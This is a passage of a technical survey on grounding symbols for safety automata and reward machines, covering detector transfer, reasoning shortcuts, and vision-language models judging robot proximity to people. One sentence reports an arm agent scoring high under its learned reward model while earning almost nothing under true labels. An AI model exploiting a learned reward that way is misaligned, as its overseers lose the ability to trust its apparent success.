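An automaton can also carry over what an agent has learned about how to fulfil it. Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2023), in *Automaton Distillation*, first train a "teacher" agent in a 7×7 grid. For each automaton state q and label σ, they average the teacher's value estimates (the future reward it expects) over all the recorded moves that triggered that transition. A "student" agent in another environment then adjusts its own estimates towards

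Q′ = β · Q_teacher(q, σ) + (1 − β) · Q_own,

where Q_own is the usual target from the student's experience, β = 0.999ⁿ, and n is the number of times the student has already trained on that transition. The teacher's weight thus halves about every 693 samples, and misleading advice eventually washes out.

The students worked in 10×10 grids or in a continuous square seven centimetres wide. One of the three game-like tasks was to collect a key, a sword and a shield before meeting a dragon. The paper reports how fast the students learned only as learning curves averaged over 20 trials, and these curves suggest that they learned faster than agents without a teacher.

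The method assumes that teacher and student have identical objectives and that each environment has a labelling function. In the grid, an agent collects an object by standing on its tile. In the continuous square, it has to come within 0.4 cm of the object. The same symbol therefore got a new hand-written test, one line long, as the fixed-vocabulary view recommends. Other symbols, such as "tools ≥ 3" in one task and the ten propositions from "gold = 1" to "gold = 10" in another, would be harder to rebuild outside a simulator. The simulator can keep track of these totals, but a real robot's detector would have to count, so the labelling function would hold memory that was supposed to be in the automaton.

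*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton. The program scores trajectories by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order and how far it was from the next one. It marks the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as preferred and fits a reward function to these preferences. For transfer, the score also includes a teacher's average value for each automaton transition. The teachers learned in grids of 5×5 to 8×8. The students faced grids of 10×10 to 20×20 with added obstacles or moved subgoals, and those with the teacher's values earned more reward per step than those without.

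The transfer results are again presented as curves. Alinejad and colleagues also report that the teacher-based scores correlate with the reward actually received (r = 0.87 over 200 trajectories), but they tested this in a single environment. Teacher and student share the automaton, the propositions and the subgoals. In a further experiment, which uses a simulated warehouse and involves no transfer, four of the 12 numbers in the raw state are flags for finished subtasks, so a detector has little left to do.

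Neither study's automaton was learned from a person, and both studies assume correct labels in the new environment. They show that a shared vocabulary is useful once someone has supplied it.

### Training detectors from labelled examples

Writing detectors by hand is hard when the input is a camera image. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train them instead. They start with a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with every state correctly labelled, and fit a neural network that predicts the label from the state. A user can then write a new reward machine over the same symbols. As the agent practises in the environment, it labels states with its own detectors and computes its reward from those labels. The true labels are not used again until the final evaluation.

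Li and colleagues tried this in two simulated environments. The first is an 8×8 grid with six coloured shapes and five propositions (red, green, blue, triangle and circle). Its dataset had 5,000 trajectories of 100 random steps each, or roughly 500,000 labelled states. In the second, a robot arm handles two drawers and three boxes, with 11 propositions such as whether the arm has lifted the red box. The researchers steered the arm by hand through 350 trajectories. A hand-written labelling function supplied the labels in both environments. Li and colleagues mention human annotation as an alternative, but a person who labelled one grid state per second would need about 139 hours to label them all.

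The same data also trains two progress estimates for each proposition, one for how soon the agent could make it true and one for how soon it could make it false. The program combines these estimates to guide the agent through tasks where rewards are rare. For "red *and* triangle" it takes the lower of the estimates for "red" and "triangle", and for "red *or* triangle" the higher. This is an approximation, because an agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle gets a high estimate for "red *and* triangle" even if the nearest red triangle is far away.

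In the grid, the agent scored a perfect 1.00 on visiting three triangles in a given order. It did equally well when it had to visit a red, a blue and a green object under the safety rule of avoiding all triangles. The agent loses a point for touching a triangle on that task, and the random trajectories in the training data averaged −0.84. The arm scored 0.61 out of 1 on revealing and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer. It also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no training trajectory included deliberate contact with more than one. Without the progress estimates, the arm scored zero on every task.

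Networks trained on the same data to predict rewards or actions for whole tasks never averaged more than 0.05 on any task. In the arm environment, one agent earned a high reward according to its learned reward model but almost none according to the true labels. Li and colleagues could see this because they had kept the true labelling function for the evaluation, but the owner of a household robot has no true labelling function to check against.

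These experiments reuse one set of detectors under many rules, all in the same environment. The knife robot instead needs one rule to work with a new set of detectors, and a new arm with new cameras would require collecting the data again. Li and colleagues also give no accuracy for individual detectors, so readers can't tell whether detector errors caused the 0.61 or, if they did, which symbol was involved.

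### Where the cost goes

Critics can object that reuse only moves the effort into building detectors, where hardly anybody measures it. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use manually designed detectors that read the simulator. Such a detector takes little effort to write and makes no mistakes, so an experiment that relies on it can't show how hard reuse would be on a real robot. None of the work described here reports how long a detector took to build for a new environment or how often it was wrong there.

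The rule may take less work to obtain than the detectors. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 labelled traces to find an automaton, so reusing one of that size saves a person from labelling about 16 traces. The five detectors in Li and colleagues' grid took 500,000 labelled states. When Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model o3 plain-English descriptions of their four grid tasks, it wrote a correct reward machine in all 20 attempts.

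Defenders of the fixed vocabulary can reply that any rule over symbols needs detectors, whether it is reused or learned afresh. Relearning the knife rule in the second kitchen would still require detectors for pick, stow and near. The robot must have some of these anyway, since it can't put a knife away unless it can tell when it has gripped one. Tasks can also share the labelling work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one labelled dataset per environment served four tasks in the grid and three with the arm. An engineer who chose the examples deliberately could probably also use far fewer than 500,000 states. Those states came from random wandering in a grid where only six of the 64 cells contain an object, so most of the labels were presumably empty.

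## Second view: learn the detectors from the automaton itself

Labelling examples for every detector takes a lot of work, but a person in the second kitchen can still judge whether an execution was acceptable. Suppose they object at a particular moment. If the knife rule is right, the robot must have taken out a knife earlier and somebody must be near it now. The objection therefore provides information about camera images that nobody has labelled.

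On this view, the engineer keeps the automaton fixed and trains a neural network to recognise its symbols until the automaton's verdicts match the person's. One advantage over using labelled examples is that the training fits the symbol "near" to the situations people object to, rather than to an old measurement such as "within one metre". If the new robot's arm is twice as long and people object from further away, the detector's range should grow.

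### How one verdict trains several detectors

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) developed this approach for reward machines, which output numerical rewards instead of verdicts. Their network takes the raw state at each step and outputs a probability for every symbol. They assume that exactly one symbol holds per step, so for the knife robot the network would divide the probability among pick, stow, near and none.

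If the symbols are uncertain, so is the automaton's state. The program therefore keeps a row of probabilities b_t, with one entry for each state. Every symbol i has a matrix M_i, which contains a 1 in row q and column q′ if the symbol leads from q to q′, and a 0 otherwise. With the states in the order q0, q1, violation, the rows of the matrix for near are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). If p_t[i] is the probability that the network gives to symbol i at step t, the update is

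b_t = Σ_i p_t[i] · b_{t−1} M_i.

This is an average of where each symbol would lead, weighted by the symbol's probability. Multiplying the state probabilities by another matrix, M_r, gives the probability of each possible reward, r_t = b_t M_r. The loss is the cross-entropy, which at each step is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed reward. Training backpropagates this loss through the matrices to adjust the network's weights. The matrices stay fixed because the machine is known.

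Suppose the knife robot starts in q0 and the network assigns the first image probability 0.8 of pick and 0.2 of none. Then b_1 = (0.2, 0.8, 0). It assigns the second image probability 0.5 each of near and none, so b_2 = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The predicted probability of a violation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the person objects at the second step, the loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, and training raises both the 0.8 and the 0.5, so a single objection trains the detectors for both pick and near.

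If the person accepts the second step, the loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and training lowers both numbers, even though one of them may have been right. The robot may have picked up a knife with nobody nearby, or approached someone while holding nothing, and a single acceptance is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Two Minecraft-like environments

Umili and colleagues tested the method on an agent that moves around a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. A fifth symbol stands for an empty cell. The raw state is the agent's coordinates in the map environment and a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the grid in the image environment. Four of the eight tasks only require the agent to visit items, in any order or in a given order. The other four also forbid one or two symbols.

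They compared three agents that shared the same learning algorithm. The first used a recurrent network, a neural network that carries memory from step to step, and had only the rewards to learn from. The second also had the reward machine but had to learn the symbols. The third had the machine and the correct labels. Over five runs per task, the agent that learned its symbols earned rewards between those of the other two, mostly close to those of the agent with correct labels, especially in the map environment. The agent with the recurrent network often stopped improving early, at a low reward. Because the comparison measures only rewards, it doesn't show how often the second agent identified each symbol correctly.

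The feedback in these experiments was much richer than a person's verdicts. The reward rose with every step the machine took towards its goal, and the simulator could compute this only because it knew the true symbols. Each experiment also used 10,000 episodes, which a person judging one every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to get through. Learning detectors from verdicts therefore saves human effort only if most of the verdicts come from a source other than a person, such as a simulator or a collision sensor.

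### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can reproduce every verdict and still report wrong symbols. Such a grounding is a *reasoning shortcut*. Let P be the set of symbols, and let α: P → P map each true symbol to the one the network reports. The map α is a shortcut if it differs from the identity and the machine produces the same outputs on α(x) as on x for every observed sequence x. Umili and colleagues call a shortcut *unremovable* if the outputs match for all possible sequences, so that more data cannot expose it.

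Suppose the rule is "never a, never b" over the symbols a, b and none, with one symbol per step and a verdict at each step. There are 3³ = 27 maps. To preserve the verdicts, α must send a and b each to a or b, and none to none. That leaves four maps. One is the identity, and the other three are wrong because one swaps a and b, one reports both as a, and one reports both as b.

The knife automaton over pick, stow, near and none has no unremovable shortcut. Of its 4⁴ = 256 maps, four sequences are enough to eliminate all but the identity:

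| True sequence | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| pick, near | violation at step 2 | the network reads pick and near correctly, since no other pair of symbols is a violation |
| pick, stow, near | acceptable | it reads stow correctly, since any other symbol there would produce a violation |
| pick, none, near | violation at step 3 | it doesn't read none as stow or near |
| none, near | acceptable | it doesn't read none as pick |

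The two rules differ because a and b lead to the same next state from every state, so no verdict can depend on which of them occurred. In the knife automaton, no two of the four symbols have the same effect in every state. If several propositions can hold at once, however, some labels do have the same effect. Among the eight labels of the full knife table, {pick} and {pick, stow} have identical rows, as do {near} and {stow, near}, and the two labels that contain both pick and near. Each pair allows 2² = 4 readings, which makes 64 verdict-preserving maps, 63 of them wrong. The wrong maps err only on whether stow is true in a step that also contains pick or near. The network cannot learn this from verdicts under the knife rule, and it doesn't need to know it to apply that rule.

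Umili and colleagues used a program to count the unremovable shortcuts for the tasks in their experiments. Out of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps on five symbols, they found an average of 27.3 ± 17.8 for the four visiting tasks and 6 ± 2 for the four tasks that also forbid something. These numbers include the identity, although the paper defines a shortcut as a map that differs from it. A hand count for "visit a and b in any order" confirms this. α may keep or swap a and b (two ways) and may send each of the other three symbols to any of those three (27 ways). This gives 54 maps, the number in the paper, of which 53 are wrong. Without the identity, the averages are 26.25 and 5.

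An engineer can run such a count before collecting any data. The program took less than a second per task on average, compared with roughly 400 seconds for checking every map by brute force.

### When the detector serves another rule

A shortcut does no harm as long as its detectors are used only for the rule they were trained on and the network makes the same confusion on new images, because a shortcut by definition gives the right verdicts for that rule. The verdicts can be wrong when another rule uses the same detectors.

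*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a review, gives the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should, even if the training data contain every combination of pedestrians and lights. But if an engineer puts the same network into an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on with people in the road because the network reports them as red lights.

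Shortcuts also make the log of labels misleading. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log records a red light as the reason. This undermines the log's role in the fixed-vocabulary view, which is to help engineers locate faults.

Marconato and colleagues discuss several remedies. Two are to label some images and to supply a few typical examples of each symbol, but neither removed all shortcuts in tests on a dataset of real driving scenes. Another is to train several networks separately and compare them. If they agree on the verdicts but disagree on the symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut, and an engineer could ask a person about only the images where they disagree. Agreement on the symbols is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same wrong map.

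### Training on many rules at once

If one rule leaves the symbols ambiguous, a second may settle them, because α then has to preserve the verdicts of both. For example, if "never a" is added as a separate rule alongside "never a, never b", the network must report a as a and never report b as a, so only the identity preserves the verdicts of both rules.

Extra rules help only if they distinguish the confused symbols. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns to read handwritten digits from the sums of two pairs, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2. They suggest adding the products as a second task and state that only the correct reading then fits. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 gets the same sums and products, because addition and multiplication don't depend on order.

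Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained one grounding network on 10,000 temporal-logic formulas. Each formula has its own machine, and all the machines share the network. The feedback is 1 when the agent completes the task, −1 when it makes the task impossible, and 0 otherwise. In one environment, the agent moves on a 7×7 grid with five kinds of item and sees an image centred on itself. The items change places in every episode. Umili and colleagues had kept them fixed, so their network had to recognise only one image per symbol. In a second environment, the agent moves continuously on a plane with coloured circles.

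On the grid, the network had learned the symbols within a million frames, or 5% of the training run. Pannacci and colleagues then gave the agent harder tasks without further training ("zero-shot"). Some had longer sequences of items than any training task, and others had more sequences to complete in parallel. The table gives the average return, where 1 means success in every episode. The earlier method, from 2020, also starts without known symbols.

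| New tasks | Learned symbols | True symbols | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, more sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid with a forbidden item, longer | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Grid with a forbidden item, more | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| Plane, longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| Plane, more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
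| Plane with a forbidden zone, longer | −0.207 | −0.175 | −0.250 |
| Plane with a forbidden zone, more | −0.185 | −0.152 | −0.299 |

On the grid, the agent that learned the symbols did almost as well as the one with true symbols. On the plane, every agent failed at the tasks with a forbidden zone, including the one with true symbols. The grounding network was right more than 95% of the time on the plane, so the agents' difficulty was in learning how to act. A monitor doesn't have to act, so it could still have used the network's detectors.

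This is good evidence that a network can learn what symbols mean from many rules together. However, it concerns new rules in a familiar environment, and the knife robot has to follow a familiar rule in a new environment. The evidence is still relevant if the robot has many rules to follow. For example, a manufacturer with 20 automata that share one vocabulary could train the detectors for a new kitchen on the verdicts of all 20.

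### Why safe behaviour teaches so little

In the experiments of Pannacci and colleagues, the network learned faster and more reliably from tasks with a forbidden item. Breaking the prohibition brings an immediate −1, while the other tasks give feedback only on completion. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) also found their method's clearest advantage over recurrent networks on such tasks, and they explain it the same way.

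These agents learned from safety rules by breaking them as often as their exploration led them to, and a household robot must not do that with a knife. Pannacci and colleagues' prohibitions also end when the agent finishes its task and receives a 1, whereas a pure safety rule such as "Never approach anyone with a knife out" never ends, so the only informative feedback is an objection.

Identifying the knife automaton's symbols depends heavily on the objections, since two of the four sequences that identified them are violations. Suppose the robot is so careful that the network receives every safe sequence but no violation. Any map that never reports pick, or never reports near, then agrees with all the verdicts, because the automaton cannot reach the violation state without both. There are 81 + 81 − 16 = 146 such maps, including the one that reports none for everything. The identity also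 agrees with the verdicts, as does the map that reads none as stow but gets everything else right, so the verdicts fail to rule out 147 wrong maps.

Now add a single violation, pick followed directly by near. All 146 maps fail, and only one wrong map is left, the one that reads none as stow. With that reading, the automaton would treat the knife as put away as soon as the robot did nothing for one step. The robot could take out a knife, pause, and walk up to somebody without an alarm. To rule this out, the network needs to see another violation, with a pause in it. (This calculation assumes that the network treats all images with the same true symbol alike. A real one would need many examples of each violation.)

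Umili and colleagues had a milder form of the problem. In one of their tasks, the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and the machine has eight states. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, the network learns nothing from failed episodes. From a successful one, it learns only that the last image contained one of the three items, not which one. They concluded that very sparse rewards are not very effective for learning the symbols, so they made the reward rise with progress.

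A person could also give the knife robot richer feedback, for example by confirming at every step whether a knife is out. Together with all the safe sequences, this would be enough to teach the network pick, stow and none, but not near. In a safe sequence, near occurs only while the knife is away, when it has no effect, so the network could just as well read it as stow or none, and no amount of safe behaviour under this rule would teach it to recognise a person.

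An engineer could stage the violations with a blunt knife and a mannequin, or produce them in a simulator. The network would then learn the proposition "near" from mannequins or simulated people, and someone would have to check that it also works with real people.

### Learning the automaton and the labels together

Dewidar and Umili drop the assumption that the automaton is known, and learn its transition and reward matrices from scratch along with the grounding network. On tasks like those in the 2024 experiments, their agent generally earned higher rewards than one with a recurrent network. It had to be given the correct number of symbols, which was five, but not the correct number of states, since 5 and 30 states gave nearly the same rewards.

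The learned symbols have no names. Swapping two symbols in the network, along with their transition matrices, leaves every prediction unchanged. Five symbols can be arranged in 5! = 120 ways, so at least 120 solutions are equally good even when the network separates the five kinds of cell perfectly. Dewidar and Umili compare rewards and do not test whether the learned symbols correspond to pickaxes and doors.

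In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn both parts from an expert's behaviour, without rewards or verdicts. Suppose an expert operates the knife robot and reaches the same spot in a corridor twice, turning back one time and walking on towards a person the other. The difference must come from what happened before, so the two histories must have led the machine to different states. Every such pair of histories is a constraint. A solver then searches for a transition function and an assignment of symbols to places that satisfy all the constraints.

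This source of information doesn't depend on violations, because even a careful expert behaves differently when a knife is out. However, the method assumes that the program has the probability that the expert will choose each action after every possible history up to a certain length.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| · u² are enough, where |S| is the number of raw states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the raw state and the two machine states can combine in at most |S| · u² ways. A longer history must therefore repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats doesn't change where either machine ends up. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four states, the bound is 256 steps.

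In practice, histories of length 9 were enough for the solver to recover the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells, up to renaming, on two tasks in a 4×4 grid. The first task was to carry goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, and the second was to patrol four rooms in order. Renaming left 12 solutions for the first task and 36 for the second. The 36 come from six ways to name the three states other than the start state, times six ways to name three of the four symbols, since the program fixes the symbol of the first cell in advance.

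The patrol task produced about 414 million constraints at length 9, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore also choose histories selectively, much as Roy and Huang choose their queries. They look for pairs of histories for which about half of the remaining candidates predict the same machine state and half predict different ones. With this method, the patrol task needed 0.15 gigabytes, and 96.6% of 30 trials narrowed the candidates to the 36 correct ones by length 13. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained.

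For the second kitchen, an engineer could use the old automaton to restore the names. The recovered machine would have to match the knife automaton state by state, and since pick, stow, near and none all have different effects, only one assignment of names would fit. This wouldn't work for "never a, never b", because nothing in the machine distinguishes a from b. The method also recovers a table that assigns a symbol to each of 16 cells, so it can't label a new camera image. Shehab and colleagues suggest that pretrained models might help extend it to such images.

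## Third view: let pretrained models detect symbols described in words

On the third view, an engineer describes each symbol in a sentence, such as "the gripper is holding a knife", and uses a large, general pretrained model to detect it. The detectors in the first two views start untrained, so somebody has to label examples or judge the robot's behaviour until they work. The pretrained model has already been trained on enormous collections of images and text, which include many knives and people.

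If this works, moving to the second kitchen takes very little effort, because the sentence stays the same even though the camera and the knives are different. Unlike learning from verdicts, this doesn't leave symbols ambiguous when the rule treats them alike, and nobody has to stage a violation.

### Asking about every image, or writing code once

There are two ways to do this. The first uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. At every step, the software sends the model the camera image with a yes-or-no question for each symbol, then assembles the label from the answers. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a careful version that asks each question in five wordings and takes a majority vote. If the answers agree, the system also asks whether the current view is good enough to answer the question,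 and if it isn't, the robot looks from another position. The vote can correct an error caused by one wording, but not an error that affects all five answers, such as a misjudged depth.

With three symbols and five wordings, the knife robot would need 15 model calls per step, or 54,000 an hour at one step per second. The automaton can reduce this number. For example, while the knife is away, the software can check for pick first, and check for near only if the model detects pick.

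The second way is to have a language model write a short program for each symbol. The model receives the symbol's description and a list of the quantities the robot's software can report. After that, only the program runs. For the symbol *near*, the program might be one line that compares the distance to the closest person with one metre. But a program can only combine quantities that something else already measures, so this one would not work if nothing on the robot locates people.

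| | Model queried on every observation | Code written once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | model calls for as long as the robot runs | a few model calls during setup |
| Speed | limited by the model's response time | usually negligible delay |
| Repeatability | answers can change with the wording or the model version | the same input gives the same output |
| Inspection | an engineer can read the question, but not why the model gave its answer | an engineer can read every condition and threshold |
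| Input | raw images | quantities from existing sensors and software |

### GPT-4o and the traffic light

An early test of the first method used a simulated traffic light. The agent drives along a road on a small grid to fetch a package, and gets a penalty if it runs a red light. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew each situation as a colour picture of the grid, with the agent as a red triangle. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name, in one word, the colour of the cell containing the triangle.

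The experiment compared GPT-4o with a network trained on 2,000 labelled episodes (about 103,000 steps) and a network with random weights. All three supplied labels to the same reward machine on 100 test trajectories. The score was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the machine's true state, averaged over all steps, with a floor of ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 to limit the effect of any single confident mistake. GPT-4o did nearly as well as the trained network and much better than the random one.

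This was a good result for a model that had no training on the task, but the task was easy to put into words. The pictures were schematic, and green, yellow and red have clear boundaries. The score also depends on both the detector and the machine, so it doesn't reveal how often GPT-4o got a colour wrong. (The rest of the study is about agents that act on unreliable labels.)

### ARM-FM: models write the machine and the detectors

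*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used the second method. One model writes a reward machine from a description of the task, a second model criticises it, and the first revises it. The models then write and check one Python function per symbol in the same way. The prompt for this second stage contains a finished machine and a list of what the simulator can report. An engineer could therefore keep an old automaton and replace only the list, which is what the second kitchen requires. *ARM-FM* did not try this, and generated a new machine for each task.

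GPT-4o wrote the machines and functions for most of the experiments. On three difficult grid tasks with keys and locked doors, agents guided by these machines earned almost the full reward, while agents without them made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, the agent learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. With the machines, simulated robot arms succeeded more often on most tasks than when they were rewarded only at the end.

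The functions use data from the simulator, not images. The one for "has key", for instance, checks whether the simulator lists the carried object as a key. For the robot arms, the simulator provides 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the objects. The experiments therefore show that a model can express a symbol in terms of known quantities, but not how to measure those quantities on a real robot.

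All the human corrections that Creus Castanver and colleagues list concern the machine or its rewards. One machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key, another gave too few intermediate rewards, and the rewards for the arms encouraged them to grasp an object and then stop. But the published code also contains questionable detectors. The function for "entered goal room" tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which is correct only on maps where the room is there. A comment in the code describes this as an example check. Another task's functions refer to a purple door and a red door, so they would never return true in a building whose doors are blue.

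The published Minecraft automaton also contains a slip. It lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond under a move from the first state to the second, although its transition table places those events later. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the training code presumably used a correct version. Still, a reader can find this slip and the leftmost-columns test in a few minutes, and could not if the same mistakes were inside a vision-language model.

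In a larger test, several open models wrote machines and functions for 1,000 grid tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models did better, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct detector code. The judge's approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with labelled states, because code can look reasonable and still refer to the wrong part of the map.

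Creus Castanver and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent without a machine, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They ran it on every image and rewarded the agent for matching a description of the finished task. The agent made no progress on any of the tasks. They suspect that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and that such abstract pictures are unlike those it was trained on. The captions also combined several conditions, such as having opened the door and reached the goal room, whereas GPT-4o only had to name a colour. This fits the idea that models do better when asked about one proposition at a time, although CLIP is also a weaker model than GPT-4o, which could explain some of the difference.

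### CEDAR: models choose from existing detectors

CEDAR, Chen and colleagues' Minecraft system, has ready-made symbols for 16 actions, 1,404 objects and 9 conditions, such as whether it is night. A search program proposes candidates and the language model prunes the list. The model's choices had an accuracy of 0.94 when compared with the symbols used in 44 validated automata.

The language model also replaces the human teacher and answers membership queries from the text of the instruction. In separate demonstrations, people corrected the resulting automata with counterexamples. They supplied eight for "sleep at night", whose automaton ended up with nine states, and four for "stay in the windswept forest", whose automaton needed only two. These corrections changed the automata and not the labels, which came from the simulator.

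Chen and colleagues distinguish errors in the automaton from symbols missing from the vocabulary. Running a faulty automaton often exposes the error. When they deliberately damaged correct automata for collecting 16 kinds of item, execution revealed the fault 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. If the model leaves a necessary symbol out of the vocabulary, part of the instruction may be lost without notice, because the automaton can still accept traces that violate that part. They did not measure how often this happens.

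CEDAR makes nearly half of the language-model queries it needs to get its first diamond early in the task. It had made 18 by the time it collected logs, compared with 4 for Voyager, an agent that writes programs. By the time it got the diamond, it had made 37, compared with Voyager's 75. Combining finished automata takes no further queries.

A small study in iTHOR, a household simulator, comes closer to the problem of the second kitchen. For each of five tasks, such as making toast, the language model chose the symbols in one call, then wrote a program in a second call to connect them to the new simulator. Four tasks succeeded right away. The fifth, cooking a potato, failed because of the camera's perspective until the automaton gained an action for looking up. However, the study didn't reuse any automaton from Minecraft, and iTHOR still supplied structured data. Chen and colleagues state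 that their method doesn't reliably extract symbols from raw images, and that physical robots would need independently validated sensing.

### Contact and distance on real robots

Results on real robot recordings are less favourable than the traffic light example. Pick and stow both depend on contact, since the robot has picked up a knife only if the gripper has closed on it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts at manipulation tasks, most by real robots, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

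The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. Models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. Longer reasoning didn't help, but cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points.

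When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success. In the knife robot, this bias could cause false alarms when the model wrongly detects that the robot has picked up a knife. It could also return the automaton to q0 with the blade still out, if the model wrongly detects that the robot has put the knife away, and the automaton would then miss the next approach to a person. An engineer would do better to detect contact with a force sensor and use the model only to classify the object in the gripper.

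Small models have done even worse at detecting nearness. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, tested three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 1,243 images from a robot's camera. People had sorted the images by eye into four levels of danger, according to how close the nearest person was. Without extra training, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on weighted F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. One of them, Qwen, recognised 40% of the most dangerous scenes, and the other two recognised less than 3%.

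The models also had to draw a box around the person. The boxes were no more accurate when the models got the danger level right than when they got it wrong, so a correct answer about danger did not indicate that the model had located the right person. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) is similarly strict about relations between objects. It requires a model to name the relation and both objects, in the right order, from the view of a fixed camera or one on the robot's wrist.

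### How close is "near"?

The main weakness of this view is that a word like "near" doesn't specify a distance, and better vision would not fix that. Someone who objected when the robot came within 60 centimetres had some limit in mind, but the word doesn't record it.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test because it combines three sets of robot recordings that count a scene as unsafe below different distances. The limits were 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, and the set with the 0.6-metre limit also counted bumper contact as unsafe. The researchers used the same prompt for all three sets, describing an unsafe state as contact, collision, "extreme proximity" or an unavoidable collision. They deliberately left out the distances because these would have revealed the rule behind the correct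 answers.

A person 55 centimetres away is therefore "unsafe" in one set and only "potentially unsafe" in the other two. A model that gives these words one fixed meaning will be wrong in at least one set, however accurate its perception.

The three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did far worse than this disagreement alone would explain. Farooq and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, input and number of past images on 34,912 frames. No combination recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. The best overall accuracy was 73%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 72%.

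Half of the combinations also gave the model readings from the robot's laser scanner, including the distance to obstacles, yet the models still almost never labelled the scene unsafe. Difficulty in judging depth from a picture therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the models apply "extreme proximity" only to scenes closer to a collision. An engineer could treat "potentially unsafe" as near too, but with 32 images of history, even Qwen, the most accurate model, recognised only 31% of the potentially unsafe frames from images alone, and 50% with the sensor readings.

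These models are small, and larger ones may well estimate distances better. They would still need to know which distance the person meant.

### Fixing the threshold with a description or examples

Supporters of this view can reply that the engineer should write a fuller description, such as "a person is within 60 centimetres of the gripper". Farooq and colleagues left the distances out, so we can't tell from their results whether this would have helped. Rudas and Kuzmenko tried longer prompts, but these added instructions for reasoning rather than a new definition of danger. The models recognised 12% of highly dangerous scenes with the shortest prompt and 32% with the longest, but their overall score fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

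Once the description contains a number, a vision-language model is probably the wrong tool for checking it. A laser scanner or depth camera can measure the distance, and one line of generated code can compare it with the limit. The hard part is then finding the limit, because the person who trained the automaton gave verdicts and may never have thought in centimetres.

A few questions could be enough for this. Suppose the limit lies somewhere between 0 and 2 metres and the person answers consistently. If each question asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, six answers narrow it down to about 3 centimetres. In practice, the limit may also depend on how fast the robot is moving or where the blade points, and people are not perfectly consistent. (It is also possible to compute a safe distance from the robot's speed and stopping time instead of asking.)

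For symbols without such a simple measurement, labelled examples can set the threshold. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a symbol by reference images instead of words. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the symbol counts as true when the current image's list is within a distance ε of a reference image's list. They offer two ways to choose ε. One picks the value that best balances misses and false alarms on labelled recordings. The other, *conformal* calibration, limits the misses:

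1. In each of n recordings, somebody marks the images in which the symbol is true. The recording's score is the largest distance between any of these images and the reference.
2. The program sorts the n scores and sets ε to the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and α is the failure rate the engineer will accept.

In a new recording from the same source, every image in which the symbol is true then falls within ε with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.1, nine recordings are enough, since k is 9 and ε is the largest score. For α = 0.01, the engineer needs 99. This guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a poor reference image could make the symbol true nearly all the time.

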